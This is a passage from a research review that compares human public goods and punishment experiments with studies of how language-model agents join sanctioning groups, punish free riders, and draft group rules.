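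Under the new rule, if the other four players paid for the police, a fifth who refused would save 50 cents but lose €4, so paying reveals little about what that player would like the group to have. The participants also never voted on the rule. In groups that had only the police, it cut average earnings by about a third, and the researchers note that those groups would have done better by replacing the police with peer punishment.

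### Voting a member out

People hesitated much less about expulsion. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups of 16 played 15 rounds, and each player received 10 experimental dollars per round. After each round except the last, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If half of the members agreed, the person spent the rest of the game in a second group, where players received only 5 dollars a round and could not expel anybody. Each member who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

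Groups that could not expel members started by contributing 67% of their money and ended at 8%. When the same people played again with the power to expel, they started at 83% and reached 98% by the twelfth round. Groups that had the power from the beginning started at 87%. They cast the most votes to expel in the opening round and usually expelled somebody straight away, before contributions had fallen. On average they expelled 2.25 of their 16 members over the game, and 1.25 when they played a second time.

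Groups expelled only their lowest contributor, or the lowest and next-lowest together. Since members could see how many votes each person had received, a failed vote could serve as a warning without costing anyone money. Expulsion did cost the group money, because the people it removed had typically just given about 6 dollars, which was worth 1.20 a round to each of the others. The benefit also lasted only as long as the threat. The working paper, *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), reports that contributions fell exceptionally steeply in the last round, when nobody could be expelled any more.

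This kind of vote solves a problem that the agents had with peer punishment. A player who punished a free rider alone could become the poorest and lose its place, while members who expel somebody by majority all pay the same small fee, and only if the vote succeeds. The agents could have written a similar rule requiring everybody to spend one token punishing any player whom a majority had named. Their trading code did include elimination as a penalty, but the overseer decided whether to use it. Rehm's fishery agents contrast more clearly with the students, because they drafted removal laws and often voted them down, while the students started expelling members in the first round. However, the students were only sending somebody to a poorer group for a few rounds, and the agents may have taken removal to mean something closer to death.

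### Agreements and graduated sanctions

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the assumption that people can't keep an agreement they are tempted to break unless an outsider enforces it. Many political theorists have shared this assumption with Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. The evidence came from laboratory groups that shared a resource anyone could overuse. Some groups could talk and make agreements, some could fine one another, and some could do both. Markussen and colleagues cite the results as evidence that communication makes peer sanctions far more efficient, because members can coordinate them. Chat was also the best predictor of successful punishment in the 360-condition experiment. The deliberating agents could propose and vote but not discuss, so they had little chance to work out together who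 should act against an offender.

The question came from field research. A 1991 version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organized themselves, monitored one another and sanctioned those who broke their commitments, without an external authority. Ostrom compared many such arrangements and listed features that the long-lasting ones tend to share. Two of these features, according to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, are that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them and that monitors actively check how people use the resource.

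The list also includes graduated sanctions, which start small and get heavier for serious or repeated offences. Other users, or officials who answer to them, may impose these sanctions. A light first penalty warns someone who made a mistake or had a bad season without driving them away, and shows everyone else that violations are noticed.

The trading agents' code was very similar, with warnings and improvement plans before elimination. One rule in the gridworld code worked the opposite way, cutting an agent's share after a first failure but raising it after repeated ones. Supporting members in difficulty is reasonable, but a scheme that becomes more generous with every offence gives a free rider a reason to keep offending. Neither code made any member responsible for monitoring, so both lacked what makes graduated sanctions work in a village.

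### Allowing punishment and requiring it

In the voting experiments, participants could vote to allow members to punish one another, but not to require it. Niranjani and colleagues count a rule as peer punishment only if it requires an agent to bear the cost of punishing. By that standard, every group in the experiment by Ertan and colleagues would score zero, as the agents did, although 102 of the groups' 160 votes allowed members to punish low contributors. The fine for non-punishers in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues comes closest to a duty to punish, but the researchers, not the participants, imposed it. So the agents' count of zero doesn't show that they behaved differently from people.

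A clearer difference may lie in how the rules changed. Ertan's groups voted three or five times in 30 rounds, and nearly all finished with a rule aimed at low contributors. The agents in the public goods game deliberated four times in 40 rounds, so they had about as many chances to revise. Yet the changes in the printed codes mostly relax the rules, as when the gridworld group halved a penalty. One printed code per setting is thin evidence for a general trend, but none of those codes shows agents becoming stricter because free riding had continued.

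People may have learned more than the agents because they saw other groups doing better under other rules, and because the punishment they voted for really happened. Their groups also stayed together, so the high contributors, who were most likely to vote for punishing low contributors in the experiment by Ertan and colleagues, were still there for the last vote. The agents' overseer tended to remove such players before the later deliberations.

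## Models that could join a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice that Gürerk's participants had, between an institution with sanctions and one without. The experiment tests whether assistant-trained models will join a group whose members can punish one another, and whether they punish after joining. This is simpler than what the thirty deliberated codes cover, because the agents wrote no rules.

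### Seven copies of one model

In each run, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Every round, each agent chose either the sanctioning or the sanction-free institution, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into that institution's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Each agent also had 20 tokens for a second stage. Agents in the sanction-free institution kept these, while members of the sanctioning institution could spend them on one another at Gürerk's rates, where each token spent gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

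Joining the sanctioning institution was therefore free, apart from the risk of punishment. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. In a group of seven, a member who withheld all 20 tokens gained about 15.4. That member would lose 18 if the other six each used one punishment token, so deterrence cost each of them little if they shared the punishing.

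The agents couldn't talk to each other. They saw what the others had contributed, earned and spent on sanctions in the last five rounds, but the program renumbered the players every round, which made it hard to retaliate or return a favor. The prompts described rewards and punishments openly and didn't give the agents a goal.

### Joining without punishing

The researchers tested four conventional models and three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. A free rider here is a player who gave 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

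| Players | Chose the sanctioning institution | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and others) | 92.9% (last round) | 18.3 | Near 0% at the end | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
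| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The figures for models are averages over all 15 rounds and usually five runs. High costs limited o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini to one run each.

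Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o joined the sanctioning institution almost every time, without the long hesitation that people showed. There they gave at least 16 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models enforce cooperation in a fundamentally different way from people, and doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

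The payoffs alone could produce this apparent aversion to punishing. A reward moves a token from one player to another, so members who reward each other equally finish where they started, but a punishment token destroys 4 tokens. When everyone contributes, players have little reason to punish.

Rewards this large can also keep group members contributing. One o1-preview agent recalled receiving 12 reward tokens in one round and 19 in the next. Losing 19 tokens would outweigh the 15.4 it could gain by withholding its contribution, so a group could threaten to deny rewards to non-contributors without destroying any tokens. But this works only if rewards depend on what each member gave, and players who care only about their own tokens would keep them rather than reward others.

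### What the ratio hides

A ratio of 0.06 could mean very few punishments or a great many rewards. The payoffs help to tell these apart, because punishment destroys wealth and rewards don't. On average:

payoff = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × punishment tokens

For Llama-3.3-70B, contributions of 18.71 should have produced a payoff of 51.2, but the actual average was 46.8. About 1.1 punishment tokens per player per round would account for the difference. The same calculation for the other models, divided by the share of turns they spent in the sanctioning institution, gives these estimates:

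| Model | Punishment tokens per turn in the sanctioning institution, at most |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 1.3 |
| o1-mini | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 3.8 |

These figures are upper limits, because a reward sent to a nonexistent player number would also lose tokens. The true figure for Llama may be well below 1.1, since a Llama agent wrote in round 13 of one run that nobody had used sanctions yet. For medium-effort o3-mini, the paper's cumulative payoffs give 0.9 instead of 1.3.

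If the estimates are roughly right, GPT-4o was the only model that almost never punished. Llama may have punished about as much as low-effort o3-mini, whose ratio is nearly four times as high. Llama's ratio would then be low because it gave away about 18 of its 20 tokens as rewards each round. That generosity fits a friendly assistant's manner, but it doesn't show that Llama refused to punish.

### Whether there was anybody to punish

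Groups of the four conventional models contained no free riders. One Llama agent wrote that it would reward full contributors and "potentially punish those who have not, if there were any". In a run with medium-effort o3-mini, every agent gave exactly 10 tokens in every round. One agent, whose notes the paper prints, assigned no rewards or punishments because nobody had departed from the norm, but it kept choosing the sanctioning institution in case somebody did.

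GPT-4o is a less clear case. Its agents gave between 6 and 14 tokens in 47% of turns, and people often punish a member who gives less than the rest. The published averages don't show whether the whole group raised its contributions together, so that nobody gave much less than the rest, or some members lagged behind and the others didn't punish them.

The groups with many free riders should provide the better test, but most of those free riders seem to have been in the sanction-free institution, where nobody could punish them. The single run of high-effort o3-mini had 105 turns (7 players over 15 rounds). Agents chose the sanction-free institution in 31 of those turns and free-rode in 31. The o1-preview agents chose it in 55 turns and free-rode in 54. The free riders were almost certainly the agents who chose that institution, so the low ratio for o1-preview doesn't show that its agents tolerated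 free riding.

On that reading, high-effort o3-mini agents punished heavily in a group that had little need for it. Members of the sanctioning institution gave at least 15 tokens in 69 of their 74 turns, yet spent up to 3.8 tokens a turn punishing one another. The players' average payoff fell to 37.0, below the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini agents contributed more than GPT-4o agents but earned almost 7 tokens less per round, probably because of punishment in groups with no free riders.

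One o1-mini agent stopped contributing after such punishment. According to its notes, it joined the sanctioning institution in round 1 to encourage higher contributions, and it gave 10 tokens. It later recorded a payoff of about −10.7 for that round, which it attributed to punishment. If the others had also given about 10, it would have had 46 tokens before sanctions, so it lost more than 50, most of them through punishment by other copies of the same model. It moved to the sanction-free institution, contributed nothing in the next round and was still free-riding in round 10. In Gürerk's experiment, people usually raised their contributions when they joined the sanctioning institution, but punishment there fell mainly on free riders.

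A shortage of free riders can therefore explain why GPT-4o and Llama punished so little relative to how much they rewarded, but not why GPT-4o-mini and high-effort o3-mini punished so much. Both of the latter are assistant-trained, so they also count against the idea that assistant-trained models are generally averse to punishing. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, so the most similar models in this experiment are OpenAI's o-series, most of which punished fairly readily.

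Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a player programmed to join the sanctioning institution and contribute nothing. If GPT-4o still didn't punish, the lack of a target couldn't be the reason.

### The reasons that agents gave

Every agent had to justify its decisions. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications into 15 categories, and an answer could belong to several. Among the models whose cooperation grew over time, which were the four conventional ones, decisions about rewards and punishments involved these reasons most often:

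- fostering cooperation, in 85.3% of justifications;
- ethics or fairness, in 35.2%;
- gaining or keeping control of the game, in 31.2%;
- avoiding retaliation, in 30.8%.

The last category, "Retaliation avoidance / Punishment aversion", covers decisions made to avoid retaliation or out of fear of it. This is prudence rather than a reluctance to punish, and a purely selfish agent would have the same reason to hold back. The category came up in only 6.1% of justifications for choosing an institution, so the agents mostly worried about retaliation when they were about to use their tokens. The worry was largely misplaced because players were renumbered every round.

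The figure for the less cooperative models is 21.8%. The paper reports the same number for three types of behavior, without margins of error, so it is probably a pooled estimate and the comparison is rough.

None of the 15 categories covers a reluctance to hurt somebody. A justification of that kind would probably count as ethical, but so would the argument that a free rider should be punished because free riding is unfair. The categories also combine rewards with punishments. Fear of retaliation accounts for some of the restraint, but harm avoidance of the kind that assistant training might produce would not show up in these figures. Finding it would require reading the justifications themselves.

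### Cheaper and dearer punishment

The researchers repeated the game with different settings for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, running it once for each change. Two of the changes were to punishment. In the weak version, the punisher paid 1 token to take 1 from the target, destroying 2 tokens of wealth instead of 4. In the costly version, the punisher paid 3 to take 3, destroying 6.

Llama chose the sanctioning institution every time in both versions, so its choice evidently didn't depend on how efficient punishment was. It contributed over 92% of its tokens. o1-mini joined in 28.0% of turns in the original game, 35.2% when punishment was weak, and 20.0% when it was costly. It may join less often when punishment is more wasteful, but a single run of each version isn't enough to establish that.

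These runs could have tested whether Llama preferred rewards because punishment destroys wealth. If that was the reason, Llama should have punished more when each punishment destroyed 2 tokens than when it destroyed 6. If Llama was averse to punishment itself, the ratio should have been low in both cases. The paper reports contributions, free riding and choice of institution for these runs, but not the ratio. The program recorded every sanction, so the researchers could still calculate it.

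Another check presented the game as a community project, with a choice between an "Independent Group" and an "Accountable Group". Llama behaved as before. o1-mini joined the accountable group about as rarely as it had joined the sanctioning institution, but its free riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of turns. The new prompt kept the word "punishment" and added that the tokens were for members who didn't invest enough, so this check can't show whether the word itself makes models less likely to join.

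*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* directly tests the effect of a sanction's wording on Qwen 2.5 models. It described the same costly sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or plain points. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions across the four model sizes tested. This is some evidence against a strong effect of wording, although the comparison covers how much agents contributed, not how often they punished.

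### Public goods games with newer models

The models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and models' willingness to cooperate has changed a lot since then. Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. It rose across generations of Google's models, from 8.3% to 56.8%.

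The gap between reasoning models and the rest may also have closed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 experiment, found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas with or without reasoning switched on. So the 2025 results are a poor guide to how much a current model will contribute, and may also be a poor guide to how it will punish.

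The 2026 public goods experiments described here gave agents a punishment stage but no choice of institution, so they can show whether agents punish but not whether current models would still join a group with sanctions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models, most from 2025 or earlier, in groups of four. Agents could punish one another at the same rate as before but could not reward anyone. For the median model, at least one agent punished another in 97% of runs, and agents spent 2.5 points each per round on punishment.

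This punishment mostly didn't help. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and they fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished. Without a punishment stage, Qwen3-14B's agents always gave half of their points and Qwen3-8B's agents gave all of theirs, so nobody stood out as a target. Yet Qwen3-4B's agents also gave everything, and they seem to have punished in at least some runs once they could.

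This result may differ from the 2025 result because the agents had different options. Agents with tokens to assign may act as if the prompt calls for assigning some, choosing rewards if these are available and punishment if they aren't. The models were also different, so this is only a conjecture. Running one model with and without the reward option would test it.

Many models also punished the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, three of the six sizes of Qwen 2.5 punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest punished low contributors more. Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. Two of those three sizes also punished high contributors more in round 1, before anyone had been punished.

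Punishment worked better in *Bias Cascade* (2026). Agents punished in every run, and final contributions were always higher than without punishment. In one published run, contributions without punishment fell from 46% to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% after the first round and stayed there, although nobody punished again. A count of punishments over the whole game would make these agents look reluctant to punish, even though early punishment had made further punishment unnecessary.

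Sanctions may matter even more for models trained to work in groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards that a group earns together. Without a punishment stage, the contributions of its smaller version, Avalon-M1-Mini, reached 81% partway through training, fell to 31% and only partly recovered. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Training for collective success alone did not make this model contribute reliably, so a rule-writer who left punishment out of its group's rules could lose a lot of cooperation.

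## Models asked directly whether to punish

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B rarely punished anyone in groups where nobody was free-riding. In a more direct test, the model is told about an offender and what it would have to give up to punish them, then decides whether to do so. Most assistant-trained models that face this choice punish the offender.

### Six points to take away thirty

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave ten models two such choices. In the second-party game, the model is the victim. The model and a partner each start with 100 points and can give the other 50, which is doubled. The model is then told that it gave and its partner did not, so it has 50 points and the partner has 200. It can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing.

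In the third-party game, participant B takes from participant C, so B gains 30 points and C loses 50. The model is a bystander that loses nothing, and it has the same two options against B.

The prompts that Li and Shirado print never use the word "punish". The second-party prompt calls the decision a "penalty phase", and the third-party prompt gives it no name. Both tell the model that future interaction is uncertain. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, and these are the numbers of times it paid to punish:

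| Models (without / with explicit reasoning) | Victim, without | Victim, with | Bystander, without | Bystander, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 13 | 4 | 98 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash / Flash-Thinking | 100 | 74 | 100 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 79 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 92 | 74 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 96 | 57 | 100 | 59 |

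Eight of the ten models punished in more than half of the trials in both games. The two exceptions, GPT-4o and o1, come from OpenAI, and they still usually punished when they were bystanders.

### Lenient victims and strict bystanders

GPT-4o punished 98 times as a bystander and 13 times as a victim, although the fee and the offender's loss were the same in both roles. A general reluctance to hurt others, or to spend points on hurting them, would have lowered both figures, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4o held back only as a victim.

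However, the two games differ in more than who suffered. The partner in the second-party game failed to give, whereas participant B took points and destroyed 20 more. Removing 30 points cancels B's gain exactly but leaves the ungenerous partner with 170 points, far ahead of the model. When the model is the victim, it has already lost half of its points, so the fee is 12% of what it has left, compared with 6% when it is a bystander. A cleaner test would keep the offence the same and change only the victim.

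Training could still explain the gap if it taught OpenAI's models to put other people's interests before their own, so that they readily defend a stranger but overlook an offence against themselves. This habit would have to come from OpenAI's own training rather than from assistant training in general, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are also assistants and punished at least 90 times out of 100 when they were the victims.

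That possibility matters for GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, because free riding resembles the second-party game. A free rider fails to give, and anyone who punishes it is also one of its victims. But GPT-OSS-120B's agents did punish one another in the public goods game, perhaps out of rivalry.

In the game where models chose between two institutions, DeepSeek-V3 seldom punished. But it punished 90 times out of 100 when it faced an actual offender here, so its restraint in the game is more likely due to a lack of free riders than to a reluctance to punish. GPT-4o hardly ever punished in the game and was also lenient as a victim here, so it may really be reluctant to punish people who fail to give.

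### A preference for Option A

Li and Shirado always listed punishment as Option A in both games, and cooperation as Option A in their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. Across these four games, Gemini-2.0-Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking did so in 388. Both models may simply have favored whichever option came first. Li and Shirado acknowledge this risk and recommend that future experiments randomize the order.

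The order of options can have a large effect on what a model chooses. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions in a prisoner's dilemma without changing the payoffs, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40.

DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence of willingness to punish. It never chose Option A when that meant cooperating, but it chose Option A 79 times as a victim and 100 times as a bystander, when that meant punishing. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking cooperated in 5 of 200 trials and punished in 155. Both models were willing to pay to punish uncooperative behavior even though they rarely cooperated.

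In every pair, the version with explicit reasoning punished less when it was the victim. Li and Shirado interpret their results as a retreat into individual self-interest. This fits o1, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished as bystanders in all 100 trials, though they had nothing to gain. The trials also repeat a single prompt, so they measure how consistently a model answers it, not how it would act across many kinds of offence.

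### Refusing a low offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other can also punish by refusing, which leaves both with nothing. Li and Shirado asked each model for the smallest offer it would accept. The averages were between 7 and 10 points for GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini models, and between 20 and 28 for the other five.

A responder who refuses an offer of 9 points loses those 9 points, while the proposer loses 91, so punishment is much more efficient here than in the other two games. Yet half of the models would have accepted a split of 90 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 was one of them, although it had punished 90 times as a victim, so a model's behavior in one punishment game does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

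Bin Tareaf's experiments support the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone in the public goods game. But as a responder in the ultimatum game, Qwen3-14B rejected low offers, those below about 25 points, so it did punish in some situations.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even in a version of the game where it would have received 40 points for refusing and the offer was only 10. This was more likely a fixed habit of accepting than extreme kindness to the proposer, because Qwen3-8B offered an average of only 22 points when it made the proposals.

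### Harsh penalties for slight unfairness

Some models punish far more readily than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants with 1,017 people. Each participant had 10 points and watched somebody divide 30 points between themselves and another person. The participant could then give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

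The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high at more unequal splits. The models also responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose.

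This all-or-nothing pattern resembles the rule that GPT-OSS-120B wrote from outside the group, which set the same penalty for small and large shortfalls. A drafter with this tendency would be more likely to write overly harsh punishments than to omit punishment.

However, one step in the experiment increased the models' punishment rates. In the main study, participants rated their emotions after seeing the division and before deciding whether to punish. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, people and models both punished less, and three of the four models changed more than people did, even though rating one's feelings adds no information about the game. The questions on the deliberating agents' proposal form could have influenced their rules in a similar way.

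### Punishment that lowered contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* has an appendix on a repeated game, which can show whether punishment helps a group, as one-off decisions can't. The game used the rules of the 16-city experiment, in which each punishment point takes 3 tokens from its target. All the players were instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

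In people, the punishment stage raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the models, it lowered them at every size:

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
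| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The contrast with people is partly due to how each group behaves without punishment. People usually contribute less as the rounds go on, and punishment can prevent that decline. The models' contributions stayed level or rose without punishment, and the 7-billion-parameter model could not have gained 12 tokens because it was already giving more than 15 out of 20. Punishment therefore had less room to raise the models' contributions, though that doesn't explain why contributions fell with punishment.

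Poor targeting may be one reason. The appendix reports estimates of how the punishment a member received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means members who contributed more received more punishment, a pattern considered antisocial in people.

| Model size (parameters) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
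| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

If the slope is in punishment points, a member of a 1.5-billion group who gave 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more points and lost about 19 tokens. Losses that large would give members good reason to stop contributing. But the targeting of high contributors can't fully explain the fall in contributions, because contributions fell just as much in the 3-billion groups, where high and low contributors received similar amounts of punishment.

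Revenge doesn't explain the targeting either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. At two sizes, the slope was already steep in the first round.

A simpler explanation is that small models misread the task. The prompt lists what each member put in the pot and then asks for a number next to each member's letter. A model that copied larger numbers for larger contributors, or treated the points as a reward, would appear to punish generosity. Researchers could check this by asking the agents, before they assign points, what a point does to the member who receives it.

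The appendix includes two caveats. The targeting slope needs replication because it changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially with the wording of the sanction. The program also recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number in an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

### Punishment by another name

The appendix's test of wording, in which the same sanction had four different names, gave these final contributions:

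| Model size (parameters) | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Of the four names for the sanction, "punishment" had the highest contributions at three model sizes and the lowest at the fourth, so there is little sign that the word itself discourages cooperation. The main comparison evidently used "deduction", since its figures match the ones for that word here. When the sanction was called a "fee", groups of the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than they did with no sanction, so the finding that sanctions lower contributions depends partly on the name.

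The author attributes the lower contributions to the cost of the sanction, not its connotations. The results were similar for different names, which supports ruling out connotations, but the experiment didn't vary the cost.

### An early comparison of three models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already found large differences between models. They used a donor game, in which players meet in pairs and one can give resources to the other, who gets twice what the donor gives up. Players never met the same partner twice, so they could not repay a favor directly, but donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round.

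Each population had 12 copies of one model. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. In a second version of the game, a donor could also spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. The prompt warned that others could do the same.

| Model | Effect of adding punishment on average resources | Share of encounters with punishment |
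|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o | Little change | 1.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Much lower | 14.29% |

The Claude populations benefited from having the option to punish, though they almost never used it. A game with 12 players and 12 rounds has 72 encounters, and Vallinder and Hughes played two games per generation, so five runs of ten generations contain 7,200 encounters. If the percentage covers all of them, Claude agents punished about four times in total, and Gemini agents punished about a thousand times.

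The threat of punishment may have been enough to make Claude agents more generous. The increase could also be due to chance, because there were only five runs and the results varied widely. Without punishment, Claude populations developed cooperation in three of the five runs, so one or two more successes would have raised the average considerably.

Claude agents could also respond to stingy players by giving them less. In the version without punishment, one of their tenth-generation strategies sharply reduced donations to anyone who had given less than 24% in the last round. Withholding a donation saves the donor money, so an agent with this policy sanctions others at no cost to itself. That makes the policy closer to the penalties in the thirty deliberated codes than to peer punishment. However, these agents were writing strategies only for themselves and did not need anyone else to agree.

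### Models of 2026

All the models in these one-off games date from 2025 or earlier. *Bias Cascade* tests newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 classic experiments on people, among them the public goods game with punishment. To compare prediction with play, the researchers first asked each model whether a change, such as adding a punishment stage, would raise or lower an outcome. They then had agents running on the same model play through the experiment.

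The score for each ability is the share of results that went in the same direction as in people, minus the share that went in the opposite direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 for predictions and 0.45 for simulations. In the seven experiments from behavioral economics, the eight models averaged 0.84 for predictions and 0.30 for simulations.

These scores measure agreement with human results, not willingness to punish, but they show that a model can correctly predict what an intervention does to a group without its agents acting accordingly. Putting GLM-5.3's own predictions in its agents' prompts raised its simulation score only from 0.45 to 0.52, which could be chance. Rephrasing the instruction that set up the agents' role had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.59.

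A rule-writing model may likewise have been trained on text about punishment in public goods games and be able to predict its effect correctly, yet never mention it in a draft. The omission would not mean that the model had considered peer punishment and rejected it.

### Using a sanction and thinking of one

In all of these experiments, the researchers had already devised the punishment and set its price, and in the one-off games they had also identified the offender. The model only had to pick an option or fill in a number. High punishment rates therefore show that most of these models have no strong objection to punishing, but not that they would think of punishment themselves if they were writing the rules.

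The agents in the thirty runs had a harder task. To write a rule for peer punishment, an agent first had to identify low contributions as the problem and recall, without a reminder on the form, that players could take tokens from one another. It then had to make punishment a duty, as the definition used by Niranjani and colleagues requires, which is a bigger step than giving up six points once. A person may be willing to confront a thief but oppose a law requiring every bystander to do so.

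GPT-OSS-120B's agents punished one another during play but never required punishment in their final rules from the same runs, so they seem to have treated the two tasks differently.

Researchers could find out where punishment drops out by giving one model a series of tasks in the same game:

1. Decide whether to punish a particular free rider.
2. Vote on a finished rule that requires members to punish free riders.
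3. Choose a rule from a list that includes peer punishment.
4. Write a rule on a blank form.

If the model supported the finished rule but never wrote one like it, the cause would be the options it generated while drafting, whereas a vote against the rule would indicate opposition to the rule itself.

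## Other groups of agents that made their own laws

GPT-OSS-120B wrote all thirty deliberated codes, and another model might have included peer punishment. Other projects have let different models propose rules for their own groups and vote on them. In an early one, *Project Sid* (2024), agents in the game Minecraft voted on amendments to a constitution, and a separate "legislator" agent added the approved changes. Later projects provide more evidence about enforcement, but their researchers built some sanctions into the simulated worlds, so an agent that used one may not have come up with it.

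### A town with laws and no enforcement

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every agent had a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and more than 120 possible actions. Each started with three credits, which it needed to recharge its energy, and died if its energy ran out.

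All five towns began with the same constitution, which had five articles:

1. Agents can amend the constitution through proposals at the town hall. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter.
2. Agents must take part in civic life and vote independently. Not participating is a violation of civic duty.
3. Equality depends on measurable contributions. Agents that produce no tangible results lose the right to influence how the city allocates resources.
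4. Agents may change their identity but remain responsible for what they did before.
5. Agents earn credits by presenting verifiable achievements to their peers, who vote on who gets the grant.

The researchers had already written a sanction against free riders into the third article, but they didn't specify who should apply it. The agents' instructions also described punching, theft and arson as crimes, and included a warning that assault might have consequences.

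The simulation imposed no sanctions. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents could report a crime at the police station, but a report had no effect. This was a deliberate choice, made to test how far agents follow shared rules without enforcement.

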